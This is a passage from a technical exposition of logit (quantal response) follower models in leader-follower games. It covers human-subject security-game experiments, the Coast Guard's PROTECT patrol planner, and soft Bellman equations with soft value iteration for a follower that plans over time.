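The formula resembles the one for a follower with a reference policy, but the weight $w(b)$ depends on the prior beliefs and the cost of information instead of being fixed in advance. It is the overall probability of choosing $b$, averaged over all the payoffs that the decision maker thought possible. The weights maximise the prior expectation of $\tau\log\sum_b w(b)\exp(v(b)/\tau)$. If the actions are exchangeable in the prior, meaning that nothing distinguishes them before the investigation starts, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

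That condition is awkward in a leader-follower game, because a follower that knows the leader's policy can usually tell its own actions apart. At $p = 0.25$, for example, it knows that R is better on average. The ordinary Gibbs response would follow if the follower began with symmetric beliefs about the leader's policy and had to spend effort to learn it. But the standard follower already knows the policy, so it can only investigate which action the leader has drawn, as when an attacker knows how often patrols go out and watches to see whether one is out tonight.

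Matějka and McKay consider a single decision maker, not a game with commitment. Their theorem still applies to this follower, with the leader's policy $\mu$ as the prior. In the running game, the weight on R is

$$w(R) = \frac{(1-p)\,e^{1/\tau} - p}{e^{1/\tau} - 1},$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. At $\tau = 0.5$ the follower behaves as follows.

| $p$ | Overall probability of R | After T | After B | Leader's payoff |
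|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.828 | 0.395 | 0.973 | 2.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.631 | 0.188 | 0.927 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.50 |

At $p = 0.5$ the two actions are exchangeable, and the follower behaves exactly like the ordinary Gibbs follower that sees the leader's action. At other values of $p$, the weights shift with the leader's policy. Suppose a leader playing $p = 0.25$ records how the follower responds to T and to B, and assumes these responses are fixed. It would expect that if it moved to $p = 0.4$, the follower would play R with probability 0.742 and its own payoff would be 2.88. In fact, the follower would play R with probability 0.631 and the leader would get 2.66.

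The leader now also has a reason to keep the follower from investigating. When $p$ is below about 0.119, the follower doesn't find investigating worthwhile and always plays R. The leader's best commitment is $p = 0.119$, the highest frequency of T that doesn't prompt the follower to check, and it yields 3.12. The follower's response has a kink at this point and gives L probability zero below it, whereas the Gibbs policy is smooth and gives every action positive probability.

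### Entropy as a mathematical device

An analyst can also add entropy without claiming anything about behaviour. Zhang and Zhou did so to recover an equilibrium in their stopping games. The temperature is then a tolerance that the analyst chooses, and evidence about human decisions is irrelevant to that choice.

The leader must still check its answer against the follower it actually faces. At $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the smoothed follower plays R with probability 0.599, which gives the leader a payoff of 2.60. An exact best responder would play R with certainty, and the leader would get 3.40. Lowering $\tau$ narrows such gaps, except where the follower's actions tie, but it also brings back the steep slopes that the entropy term was added to remove.

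### One noisy player or two

Much of the evidence for logit choice comes from tests of quantal response equilibrium, McKelvey and Palfrey's concept for games in which all players respond noisily. Each player's expected payoffs then depend on the other's choice probabilities, so with a common temperature the two policies must satisfy

$$\nu(b) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_a \mu(a)\,r(a,b)\Big), \qquad \mu(a) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_b \nu(b)\,u(a,b)\Big)$$

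at the same time. A solution is a fixed point. One always exists, but finding it usually takes numerical work. The running game is an easy case, because T gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does. At $\tau = 0.5$ the leader therefore plays T with probability 0.881, the follower plays R with probability 0.179, and the leader gets 2.24. By committing to $p = 0.25$ against the same follower, it would get 2.71.

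In some games, each player's reaction to the other's noise has large effects. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a claim and the lower claimant earns a bonus. For some payoffs, both players make the lowest claim in the Nash equilibrium, while the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest.

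The leader doesn't react once it has committed, so the follower's response can be computed without solving for a fixed point. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) add noise only to the attacker's choices, because the defender has a computer to work out its policy. They also reject models in which people reason a limited number of steps about one another, because the attacker can observe the defender's policy.

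Tests of quantal response equilibrium therefore combine two hypotheses, that people respond noisily and that they correctly anticipate everyone else's noise. Only the first matters for a follower that knows the leader's policy. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) provides some evidence on each separately. In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the stakes grow. Adding quantal response to a model of limited strategic reasoning significantly improved its fit in every class of game, and the combined model fit the pooled data better than quantal response equilibrium did. Other researchers also use the response rule without the equilibrium, and *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes it as a common building block of behavioural models.

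*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) fits another alternative model, in which the players' actions can be correlated, to data from twelve games that Selten and Chmura ran with people. The model fits much better than logit equilibrium, which is unsurprising because it also has a separate parameter for each action of each player. The correlation has no counterpart when a follower sees only the leader's policy, because the follower's choice then can't depend on which action the leader draws.

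### What the model rules out

Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted shocks can reproduce any set of choice probabilities in any finite game, as long as every action has a positive probability. A good fit is therefore little evidence for the model unless the shocks are restricted. Requiring the shocks to have mean zero is not enough, even if they must also be either independent across actions, with distributions that may differ, or identically distributed, with correlation allowed. The result also covers a single decision maker, and therefore a follower facing a fixed commitment.

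In the running game, a simple shock distribution is enough to do this. At $p = 0.25$ the follower expects a payoff of 0.25 from L and 0.75 from R. Suppose that R has no shock, while the shock to L is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The average shock is zero, yet the follower plays L, the worse action, 90% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues accept that the model needs restrictions, and propose four:

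- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

The Gibbs policy satisfies all four conditions, and so do many other rules. Still, in a matching-pennies game where one outcome pays the row player 9, the conditions rule out five-sixths of all possible pairs of choice probabilities.

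The fourth restriction can fail even for fairly ordinary shocks. Goeree and colleagues show that if the shocks to some actions vary much more than the shocks to others, people may choose a worse action more often than a better one. A leader could face this problem if it knows the follower's payoffs from some actions well but can only guess at the rest. Haile and colleagues raise a difficulty with the third restriction, which compares behaviour across games. Deriving it from a model of shocks requires the distribution of the shocks to stay the same when the payoffs change.

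The logit formula makes sharper predictions, but one commitment in a two-action game can barely test them. If the follower plays R 73.1% of the time at $p = 0.25$, a temperature of 0.5 fits perfectly, but every frequency between 50% and 100% has some temperature that fits it. To test the formula, the leader can change its policy. With $\tau = 0.5$, the follower should play R 59.9% of the time at $p = 0.4$ and 88.1% at $p = 0$. The frequency of R should fall as $p$ rises even without the logit formula.

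Leader-follower games are well suited to such tests. In a simultaneous game, changing one player's payoffs usually changes the opponent's behaviour too, which alters the first player's expected payoffs again. Haile and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving the opponent payoffs that don't depend on the player under study. A committed leader has the same effect, because its policy stays as the experimenter set it.

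Hoelzemann and colleagues tested quantal response in the laboratory, using matching pennies games with varying payoffs. They estimated participants' utility from money and the distribution of their errors without assuming a shape for either. They strongly rejected the logit formula. Participants made more small and very large errors than logistic errors would predict, and fewer of moderate size. They also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. Under the usual strict assumptions, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants, but with flexible utilities and errors the figure fell to 30%. The evidence against the exponential form is therefore much stronger than the evidence against the general idea that people respond noisily to payoffs.

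In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues avoid choosing a functional form and predict a set of possible outcomes rather than a single one. A leader would then have to guard against a range of follower responses instead of optimising against one.

### Duplicated actions

In the logit formula, the ratio of two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on which other actions are available. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that this gives strange results when one action is a copy of another. Suppose the modeller lists R twice in the running game, as R1 and R2 with identical payoffs. At $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the total probability of R rises from 0.731 to 0.845 and the leader's predicted payoff rises from 2.71 to 2.94. Listing L twice instead would lower the prediction to 2.40. The leader might therefore choose a different policy even though only the description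 of the game has changed.

In the costly-information model, a follower that knows two actions are duplicates ignores one of them. The model also allows an added action to make an existing one more likely, which Matějka and McKay note can't happen with random payoff shocks. Adding an action and observing how often people choose the others could therefore help distinguish the two accounts. A leader that only wants to correct the prediction needs only a reference policy. Giving L a reference probability of 1/2, and R1 and R2 1/4 each, brings the total probability of R back to 0.731.

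The correction would be wrong if the similar actions were distinct. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, model a defender that places decoys in a computer network containing several servers with the same weakness. These servers are equally attractive to an attacker. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker will choose the one that suits the defender best, whereas an attacker that follows the logit rule splits its attacks evenly among them. The Stackelberg assumption overstates the value of the defender's commitment by about half a point in one of their games and about 17 points in another.

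Planning for a quantal response raised the defender's payoff by 46% to 175% across 25 sets of game parameters and 144 scenarios in which the defender misjudged the attacker. The gains are good evidence that relying on favourable ties is risky, but the attackers were simulated, so the results don't show how real intruders choose between identical servers.

### Payoff units

A temperature means little without the scale of the payoffs, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about fitted values of $1/\tau$. Changing the payoff units only requires rescaling the temperature by the same factor. A more serious problem is that people's temperatures may change when the real stakes do.

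With a fixed temperature, raising the stakes should make people's choices much less variable. If all the follower's payoffs in the running game were 100 times larger, it would almost never play L at $p = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which participants' choices remained just as variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. A power law fitted those data better. It makes each action's probability proportional to its payoff raised to some power, so multiplying all the payoffs by a constant doesn't change the probabilities.

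A drawback of the power law is that adding a constant to the payoffs changes the prediction. With a power of 1, the follower at $p = 0.25$ plays R with probability 0.75. If both induced payoffs rise by 1, the probability drops to 0.58. The rule also needs positive payoffs, unless the modeller transforms them first.

Haile and colleagues report similar problems in other experiments. Some researchers found that the best-fitting noise depended on the scale of the payoffs, and others that it changed as players gained experience. A leader that measures $\tau$ at low stakes therefore has little reason to trust that value at high stakes.

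### Tests on human attackers

The most relevant experiments give people the follower's role and tell them the leader's policy. Yang and colleagues used an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The participant attacks one of eight gates, three of which have guards. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. A gate with a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3 has an expected payoff of 1.51. Like the follower in the running game, the participant knows the defender's policy but not which gates are guarded.

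*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version of the experiment, which compared five defender strategies with 40 participants. For the larger study, Yang and colleagues first had 80 people play 35 games and fitted the models to their choices. The fitted temperature in the quantal response model was 1.82, with rewards ranging from 1 to 10 points. Data from an earlier experiment by Pita and co-authors gave 1.32.

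New participants then faced ten defender strategies for each of seven sets of payoffs. Between 80 and 91 people played each of the 70 resulting games. They received 50 cents plus one cent per point, and learned their results only at the end.

Three of the strategies were designed for an attacker who follows a quantal response. Two used the standard model with different temperatures, and the third gave extra weight to the least-guarded gate. In six of the seven sets of payoffs, all three earned the defender significantly more than the strategy designed for a perfectly rational attacker. They also beat COBRA, the previous leading method, in five of the seven, although for one strategy one of those differences was significant only at the 10% level. COBRA guards against any attack whose payoff is close enough to the best, and largely neglects the rest. In one game it left a gate almost unguarded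 because an attacker there could gain only 1 point and could lose 10. About 10% of participants attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

The rival behavioural model was prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Strategies planned for such an attacker, using standard parameter values, did significantly worse than the quantal response strategies in all seven sets. A version that also allowed for small errors by the attacker did better, and roughly matched the quantal response strategies in some sets.

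These margins probably overstate what a defender would gain in a typical game, because Yang and colleagues chose four of the seven sets from those where the competing methods recommended clearly different policies. They took the other three from the earlier experiment.

They also compared the models' predictions with people's choices. The figures below are for games they had not used to fit the models.

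| Model of the attacker | Distance from actual choice frequencies | Participants who did not choose the predicted gate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0.76 | 67% |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | 0.81 | 71% |
| Quantal response, $\tau = 1.82$ | 0.22 | 67% |
| Quantal response with extra weight on the least-guarded gate | 0.21 | 65% |

Quantal response predicted the spread of choices far better than perfect rationality did, but was no better at predicting which gate a participant would choose. It could hardly have been better at this, because the Gibbs policy always gives its highest probability to the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the one a perfectly rational attacker picks. The distance measure also favours any model that spreads its predictions, because a model that predicts a single gate scores badly whenever participants disagree.

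A second experiment, with 80 people and four new sets of payoffs, tested the extra weight on the least-guarded gate. It helped significantly in two sets, where the defender would have lost at least 6 points from an attack on that gate. More than 10% of participants attacked the gate when the defender used the standard quantal response strategies. Nobody attacked it when the defender accounted for its extra appeal and guarded it more heavily. In the other two sets, where the loss was only 1 point, the strategies did about equally well.

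### Changing what goes inside the exponential

Pita and co-authors then developed MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from any deviation by the attacker to a fixed multiple of what the attacker loses by deviating. It does this without trying to predict the attacker's behaviour. MATCH beat planning for the standard quantal response in more than 100 sets of payoffs, even after the researchers re-estimated the temperature from plentiful data.

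Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the trouble lay in the payoffs and not in the noise. They kept the exponential form but replaced the attacker's expected payoff from a target with a simple score:

$$-9.85 \times \text{probability of a guard} + 0.37 \times \text{reward} + 0.15 \times \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty is a negative number. They called the result subjective-utility quantal response, or SUQR, and estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games. The derivation of the Gibbs policy still works for an attacker that maximises this score plus entropy. The leader's policy is still inside the exponential too, but it no longer enters through the induced payoff.

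The two models predict different responses to added guards. Under SUQR, a 0.1 increase in the probability that a target is guarded multiplies the odds of an attack on it, relative to any target whose protection stays the same, by 0.37, whatever the target's value. Under the standard model with $\tau = 1.32$, the factor is 0.43 for a target with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, but 0.86 for one with a reward and penalty of 1. People seem to pay more attention to guards, and less to rewards and penalties, than expected payoffs imply.

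Nguyen and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 sets of payoffs. Under a strict statistical test, the observed choices were consistent with the standard model in 8% of the sets and with the improved model, SUQR, in 51%.

They then compared defender strategies in 22 sets of payoffs. The whole study involved 11,102 games and 547 people, including a group of 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which each method earned the defender significantly more.

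| Attackers | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, re-estimated weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR's advantage was largest when its weights came from the same kind of game and the same kind of people. Much of that advantage disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH by giving it SUQR's score and a better-chosen limit on losses. SUQR then beat the improved MATCH in five sets and lost to it in three.

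The experts were somewhat more precise than the online workers, with a fitted temperature of 1.10 under the standard model, compared with 1.30. They were still far from perfectly rational, and planning for SUQR beat planning for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets, significantly in 19.

### Patrolling the Port of Boston

The US Coast Guard has used a quantal response model to schedule real patrols. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) describe the system, PROTECT, in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*. It began operating in the Port of Boston in April 2011, and they believe it was the first use of such a model in real security operations. PROTECT chooses randomly among patrols that cover several areas of the port, with more or less effort in each. Risk analysts scored the targets by economic damage and loss of life, and the designers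 assumed for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

An and colleagues chose a temperature to hedge against their uncertainty about the attacker, rather than estimating it from past attacks. With their payoffs, an attacker with $\tau = 2$ would choose almost at random, while one with $\tau = 0.25$ would nearly always choose the same target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised them to consider a broad range, so they treated every value of $1/\tau$ between 0.5 and 4 as equally likely. They then chose the single value that would give the defender the best average result across this range, which was $1/\tau = 1.5$, or $\tau = 0.67$. This temperature can't be compared directly with those of Yang's or Nguyen's participants, because the port's analysts scored the targets on a different scale.

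In simulations, patrols planned for a quantal-response attacker performed better than those planned for a perfectly rational one when there were errors in the payoffs, the attacker's observations or the execution of patrols. The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success and began testing the system in New York. Its evaluation included a team of mock attackers, who compared the patrols before and after PROTECT. This is useful evidence that a port can run such a system and that its schedules stand up to scrutiny, but it doesn't show how closely a real attacker's choices would follow the logit rule.

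## Computing the response of a follower that plans over time

A follower that acts repeatedly has to consider how each action affects its future as well as its immediate reward. For example, a household that saves this year has more to spend next year, and a government that taxes income changes how much saving is worth. The follower's best response is still a Gibbs policy in every situation, but the exponent now includes the value of its future choices. That value depends on how the follower will act later, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

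### The decision process behind a fixed leader policy

Chen and colleagues set up a game with $H$ steps. At each step, both players see the current state $s$. The leader draws an action $a$ from its policy $\mu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the follower chooses $b$ without seeing $a$. The leader receives $u(s,a,b)$ and the follower receives $r(s,a,b)$. The game then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The leader announces its policy for all $H$ steps at the outset and can't revise it.

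Once $\mu$ is fixed, the follower can treat the leader as part of the environment, as the electricity customers do in the tariff model in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025). The follower then faces a Markov decision process, a decision problem over time in which rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

To find those rewards and probabilities, let $V(s')$ be the value to the follower of arriving in $s'$, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next step relative to this one. Averaging over the leader's draw, action $b$ in state $s$ is worth

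$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big] = r^{\mu}(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^{\mu}(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s'),$$

where

$$r^{\mu}(s,b) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a,b), \qquad P^{\mu}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The induced reward $r^\mu$ is the induced payoff of the one-shot game, computed for each state. The induced transition probabilities $P^\mu$ have no counterpart in the one-shot game. We can average the rewards and transition probabilities separately, even if the leader's action affects both, because the follower cares only about the expected sum. If the leader's policy also depends on the follower's action, $\mu(a \mid s,b)$ replaces $\mu(a \mid s)$ in both averages.

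The reduction requires the leader's policy to depend only on the current state. If the leader punishes the follower for an action it took three steps ago, the state must record that action. The follower's state also depends on what the follower observes. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, mainly consider a follower that sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Its state is then the pair $(s,a)$, and it averages over the leader's next action but not the current one.

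The rest of this section uses one small example. The follower starts outside a gate and can play "safe", which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the game, or "venture". The leader opens the gate with probability $\theta$. If the follower ventures and the gate is open, it reaches a state G, where it chooses between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0. If the gate is closed, the game ends and the follower gets nothing. The gate's state fully determines where venturing leads, but the follower doesn't see the leader's draw, so its induced probability of reaching G by venturing is $\theta \times 1 + (1-\theta) \times 0 = \theta$.

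### What the leader can change

The leader in this example affects the follower only through the transitions. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) studies leaders that can directly set the rewards, transitions and starting state of the follower's decision process. If the follower has a reference policy, the leader can also influence the follower through that policy.

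| Lever | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $r^\mu$ | a sales tax that makes consumption less attractive |
| Transitions | $P^\mu$ | an income tax that slows the growth of a household's wealth |
| Starting state | how often the follower meets each state | a grant paid to new households |
| Reference policy | the follower's habits or defaults | a savings plan that enrols people automatically |

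Thoma and colleagues give the two tax examples. They also describe contracts for a principal that can't see the agent's action and so pays according to how the state changes. Outside circumstances or personal tastes can vary in their framework, and the follower then has a separate decision process and response for each case.

Changing the starting state only changes how much each part of the follower's policy matters to the leader. Unlike the other levers, it doesn't alter the policy itself. For example, the follower's policy at G is the same however often it gets there.

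Some changes to the rewards also leave the follower's policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this happens when the follower's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ rises by $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, for any function $\phi$ of the state. In the gate example with $\gamma = 1$, suppose the leader pays the follower 0.3 on reaching G and charges it 0.3 on leaving. The follower foresees the charge, so it ventures exactly as often as before. To change its behaviour, the leader has to let it keep some of the money.

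### The soft Bellman equations

The follower chooses a policy $\nu_h(b \mid s)$ for each step $h$ and state $s$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\Big(r^{\mu}(s_h,b_h) + \tau H(\nu_h(\cdot \mid s_h))\Big)\Big].$$

At the last step, the follower faces the one-shot problem in each state, with $r^\mu(s,b)$ as the payoff of action $b$. It therefore plays the Gibbs policy, and the most it can obtain is the soft value $V_H(s) = \tau\log\sum_b \exp(r^\mu(s,b)/\tau)$.

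Now move back one step. Whatever the follower does at step $H-1$, it will want to respond optimally at step $H$, and it can do so in every state at once because its policy may differ between states. Arriving in $s'$ is therefore worth $V_H(s')$. The follower's problem at step $H-1$ is to maximise

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\Big[r^\mu(s,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P^\mu(s' \mid s,b)V_H(s')\Big] + \tau H(\nu(\cdot \mid s)).$$

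The bracket is a fixed number for each action, so this is again the one-shot problem, with the bracket in place of the payoff. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_h(s,b) = r^{\mu}(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^{\mu}(s' \mid s,b)\, V_{h+1}(s'),$$
$$V_h(s) = \tau \log \sum_b \exp\big(Q_h(s,b)/\tau\big),$$
$$\nu_h(b \mid s) = \exp\big((Q_h(s,b) - V_h(s))/\tau\big),$$

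with $V_{H+1} = 0$. The ordinary Bellman equations for a perfectly rational follower have $\max_b Q_h(s,b)$ in the second line.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same recursion by writing the objective at each step as a soft value minus a KL divergence. Adding up those divergences over time gives a useful extension of the one-shot identity. If the follower uses some other policy $\nu$ instead of the optimal $\nu^*$, its loss is

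$$\tau\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\nu_h(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \nu^*_h(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the states that the follower visits under its actual policy $\nu$. The loss is never negative, so no other policy does better. A deviation in a state that the follower rarely visits costs it very little, and a leader should expect predictions about such states to be the least reliable.

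### Solving for a follower with no final step

With a fixed number of steps, one backward pass solves the problem exactly. Without a final step, the backward pass has no starting point, but if $\gamma$ is below 1, the response no longer depends on the step number and repeated passes converge to it. This procedure is called soft value iteration.

1. Compute $r^\mu$ and $P^\mu$, and set $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state, or use any other guess.
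2. Compute $Q_{k+1}(s,b) = r^\mu(s,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P^\mu(s' \mid s,b)V_k(s')$.
3. Compute $V_{k+1}(s) = \tau\log\sum_b\exp(Q_{k+1}(s,b)/\tau)$. Subtracting the largest $Q_{k+1}(s,b)$ before taking exponentials, and adding it back afterwards, avoids numerical overflow.
4. If $V_{k+1}$ and $V_k$ differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$ in any state, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Return the policy $\exp((Q_{k+1}(s,b) - V_{k+1}(s))/\tau)$.

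For a follower with two actions in each of ten states, each pass updates 20 action values, so there is no need to check all 1,024 plans.

The iteration converges because the log-sum-exp doesn't amplify differences between action values computed from different guesses. If no action value rises by more than $c$, every exponential grows by a factor of at most $e^{c/\tau}$, so the soft value rises by at most $c$. Likewise, if no action value falls by more than $c$, the soft value falls by at most $c$. If two guesses, $V$ and $V'$, differ by at most $c$ in every state, the action values computed from them differ by at most $\gamma c$, because each difference is $\gamma$ times an average of $V - V'$ over next states. The new soft values therefore also differ by at most $\gamma c$, so each pass multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. This makes the update a contraction,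 and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, $V^*$, which the iteration approaches from any starting guess.

*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the contraction for a broader family of regularisers. The KL argument above shows that the policy computed from $V^*$ is optimal even among policies that change over time, since the loss formula still holds as $H$ grows. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends both results to a follower that knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) proves a similar result with a reference policy, and the response is still a Gibbs policy. This caution matters to a leader whose commitment is vague. In the gate example with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma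 = 1$, a follower that knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.6 and 0.8 would plan for 0.6 and venture with probability 0.57, compared with 0.67 if it knew $\theta$ was 0.8.

The stopping rule also bounds the error. If the last pass changed no value by more than $\delta$, then $V_k$ was within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$, and after the last pass

$$\max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

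The action values $Q_{k+1}$ satisfy the same bound. A more patient follower's response takes longer to compute. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 passes at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

A leader usually cares more about the follower's probabilities than its values, and the probabilities are more sensitive to error. The log of each probability is $(Q-V)/\tau$, so it can be off by up to $2\gamma\delta/(\tau(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the probabilities are accurate to within about 4% at $\tau = 0.5$, but at $\tau = 0.01$ they are guaranteed only to within a factor of six. The tolerance should therefore shrink in proportion to the temperature.

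Soft value iteration computes the response of a follower with temperature $\tau$, which differs from that of a perfectly rational follower. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) illustrates the difference on a small navigation problem, where the error relative to the rational optimum never disappears at a fixed temperature but does when the temperature is gradually lowered. An analyst who added entropy only for convenience needs to control this error, whereas for a leader modelling a noisy follower, the difference is part of the predicted behaviour.

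The simplest bound on that error adds up the one-shot bound of $\tau\log n$ over time, with discounting. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses this approach to bound the loss in payoff by $\tau\log n/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 34.7, a hundred times the one-shot bound. The bound is very loose at low temperatures. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the loss falls exponentially in $1/\tau$, at a rate that depends on the problem. Halving an already low temperature should therefore reduce the loss by much more than half.

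### Myopic and farsighted followers

In the gate example, let $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. Starting at the end, the soft value of G is

$$V(G) = 0.5\log(e^{1/0.5} + e^{0/0.5}) = 0.5\log(8.389) = 1.063.$$

Back at the gate, "safe" is worth 0.5 and "venture" is worth $1.063\,\theta$, so the follower ventures with probability

$$\nu(\text{venture}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big((0.5 - 1.063\,\theta)/0.5\big)}.$$

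A myopic follower has $\gamma = 0$ and considers only its immediate reward. Venturing gives no immediate reward, so the follower ventures with the same probability whatever the leader does with the gate.

| $\theta$ | Value of venturing at $\gamma = 1$ | Probability at $\gamma = 1$ | Probability at $\gamma = 0.5$ | Probability at $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
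| 0.2 | 0.213 | 0.360 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.385 | 0.269 |
| 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.463 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 1.063 | 0.755 | 0.516 | 0.269 |

Increasing $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the farsighted follower's probability of venturing from 0.36 to 0.67. To get the same probability of 0.67 from a myopic follower, the leader would have to pay it 0.85 immediately each time it ventured.

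A myopic follower is much easier for the leader to model. Each state becomes a separate one-shot game, and the leader can predict the follower's response from the follower's rewards alone. For a farsighted follower, the leader must also know the transition probabilities, and changing its policy in one state can alter the follower's behaviour in every state from which the follower might reach that one. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the closest earlier work on learning to lead such games had assumed followers that were both myopic and perfectly rational. That assumption might suit a stream of one-off customers, but it is hard to defend for a taxpayer or a burglar who plans ahead.

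Levine points out that applying a discount factor $\gamma$ is equivalent to not discounting in a process that has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step, which may help a leader choose the value of $\gamma$. A follower may therefore act as if it were short-sighted because it doubts that the game will last. A leader that could reassure it that the game will continue would raise $\gamma$ and gain influence over the follower's present behaviour.

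### The attraction of having more options

The soft value of G is 1.063, although no action there has a payoff above 1. The excess comes from the entropy reward the follower expects in G, and this reward affects the follower's choice at the gate. At $\theta = 0.48$, venturing has an expected payoff of at most 0.48, yet the follower is slightly more likely to venture than to take the safe 0.5.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose G has ten actions that pay nothing instead of one, alongside the good action. Its soft value rises to 1.428, and at $\theta = 0.8$ the follower ventures with probability 0.78, up from 0.67. Once there, it picks the good action only 42% of the time, down from 88%. The model therefore predicts that the follower is more likely to enter G even though it earns less there on average. Entropy rewards also add up over long horizons. With $\tau = 0.5$ and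 $\gamma = 0.99$, a state with two actions that pay nothing and lead back to it has a soft value of 34.7.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the follower is noisy. If the noise comes from real payoff shocks that the follower will see on arriving in G, the soft value is correct and extra options are valuable to it. For example, a diner who doesn't yet know what they will want to eat has good reason to prefer a restaurant with a longer menu.

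If the noise consists of mistakes, there is no such benefit. A follower that foresees its own errors should value G at its expected payoff, 0.881. If precision takes effort, the follower should value G at 0.717, the soft value less $\tau\log n$. A follower could also overlook its future errors and value G at 1. The table compares these cases at $\tau = 0.5$, with the same Gibbs rule for the choice at the gate.

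| How the follower values G | Value of G | $\theta$ at which it is equally likely to venture or play safe | Probability of venturing at $\theta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shocks, seen on arrival | 1.063 | 0.470 | 0.669 |
| Overlooks its future mistakes | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| Expects its future mistakes | 0.881 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| Expects to pay for precision | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.537 |

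All these followers behave identically once they are in G. A leader therefore can't determine which row applies from data on one-shot choices, and choosing the wrong one changes the predicted probability at the gate by up to 0.13.

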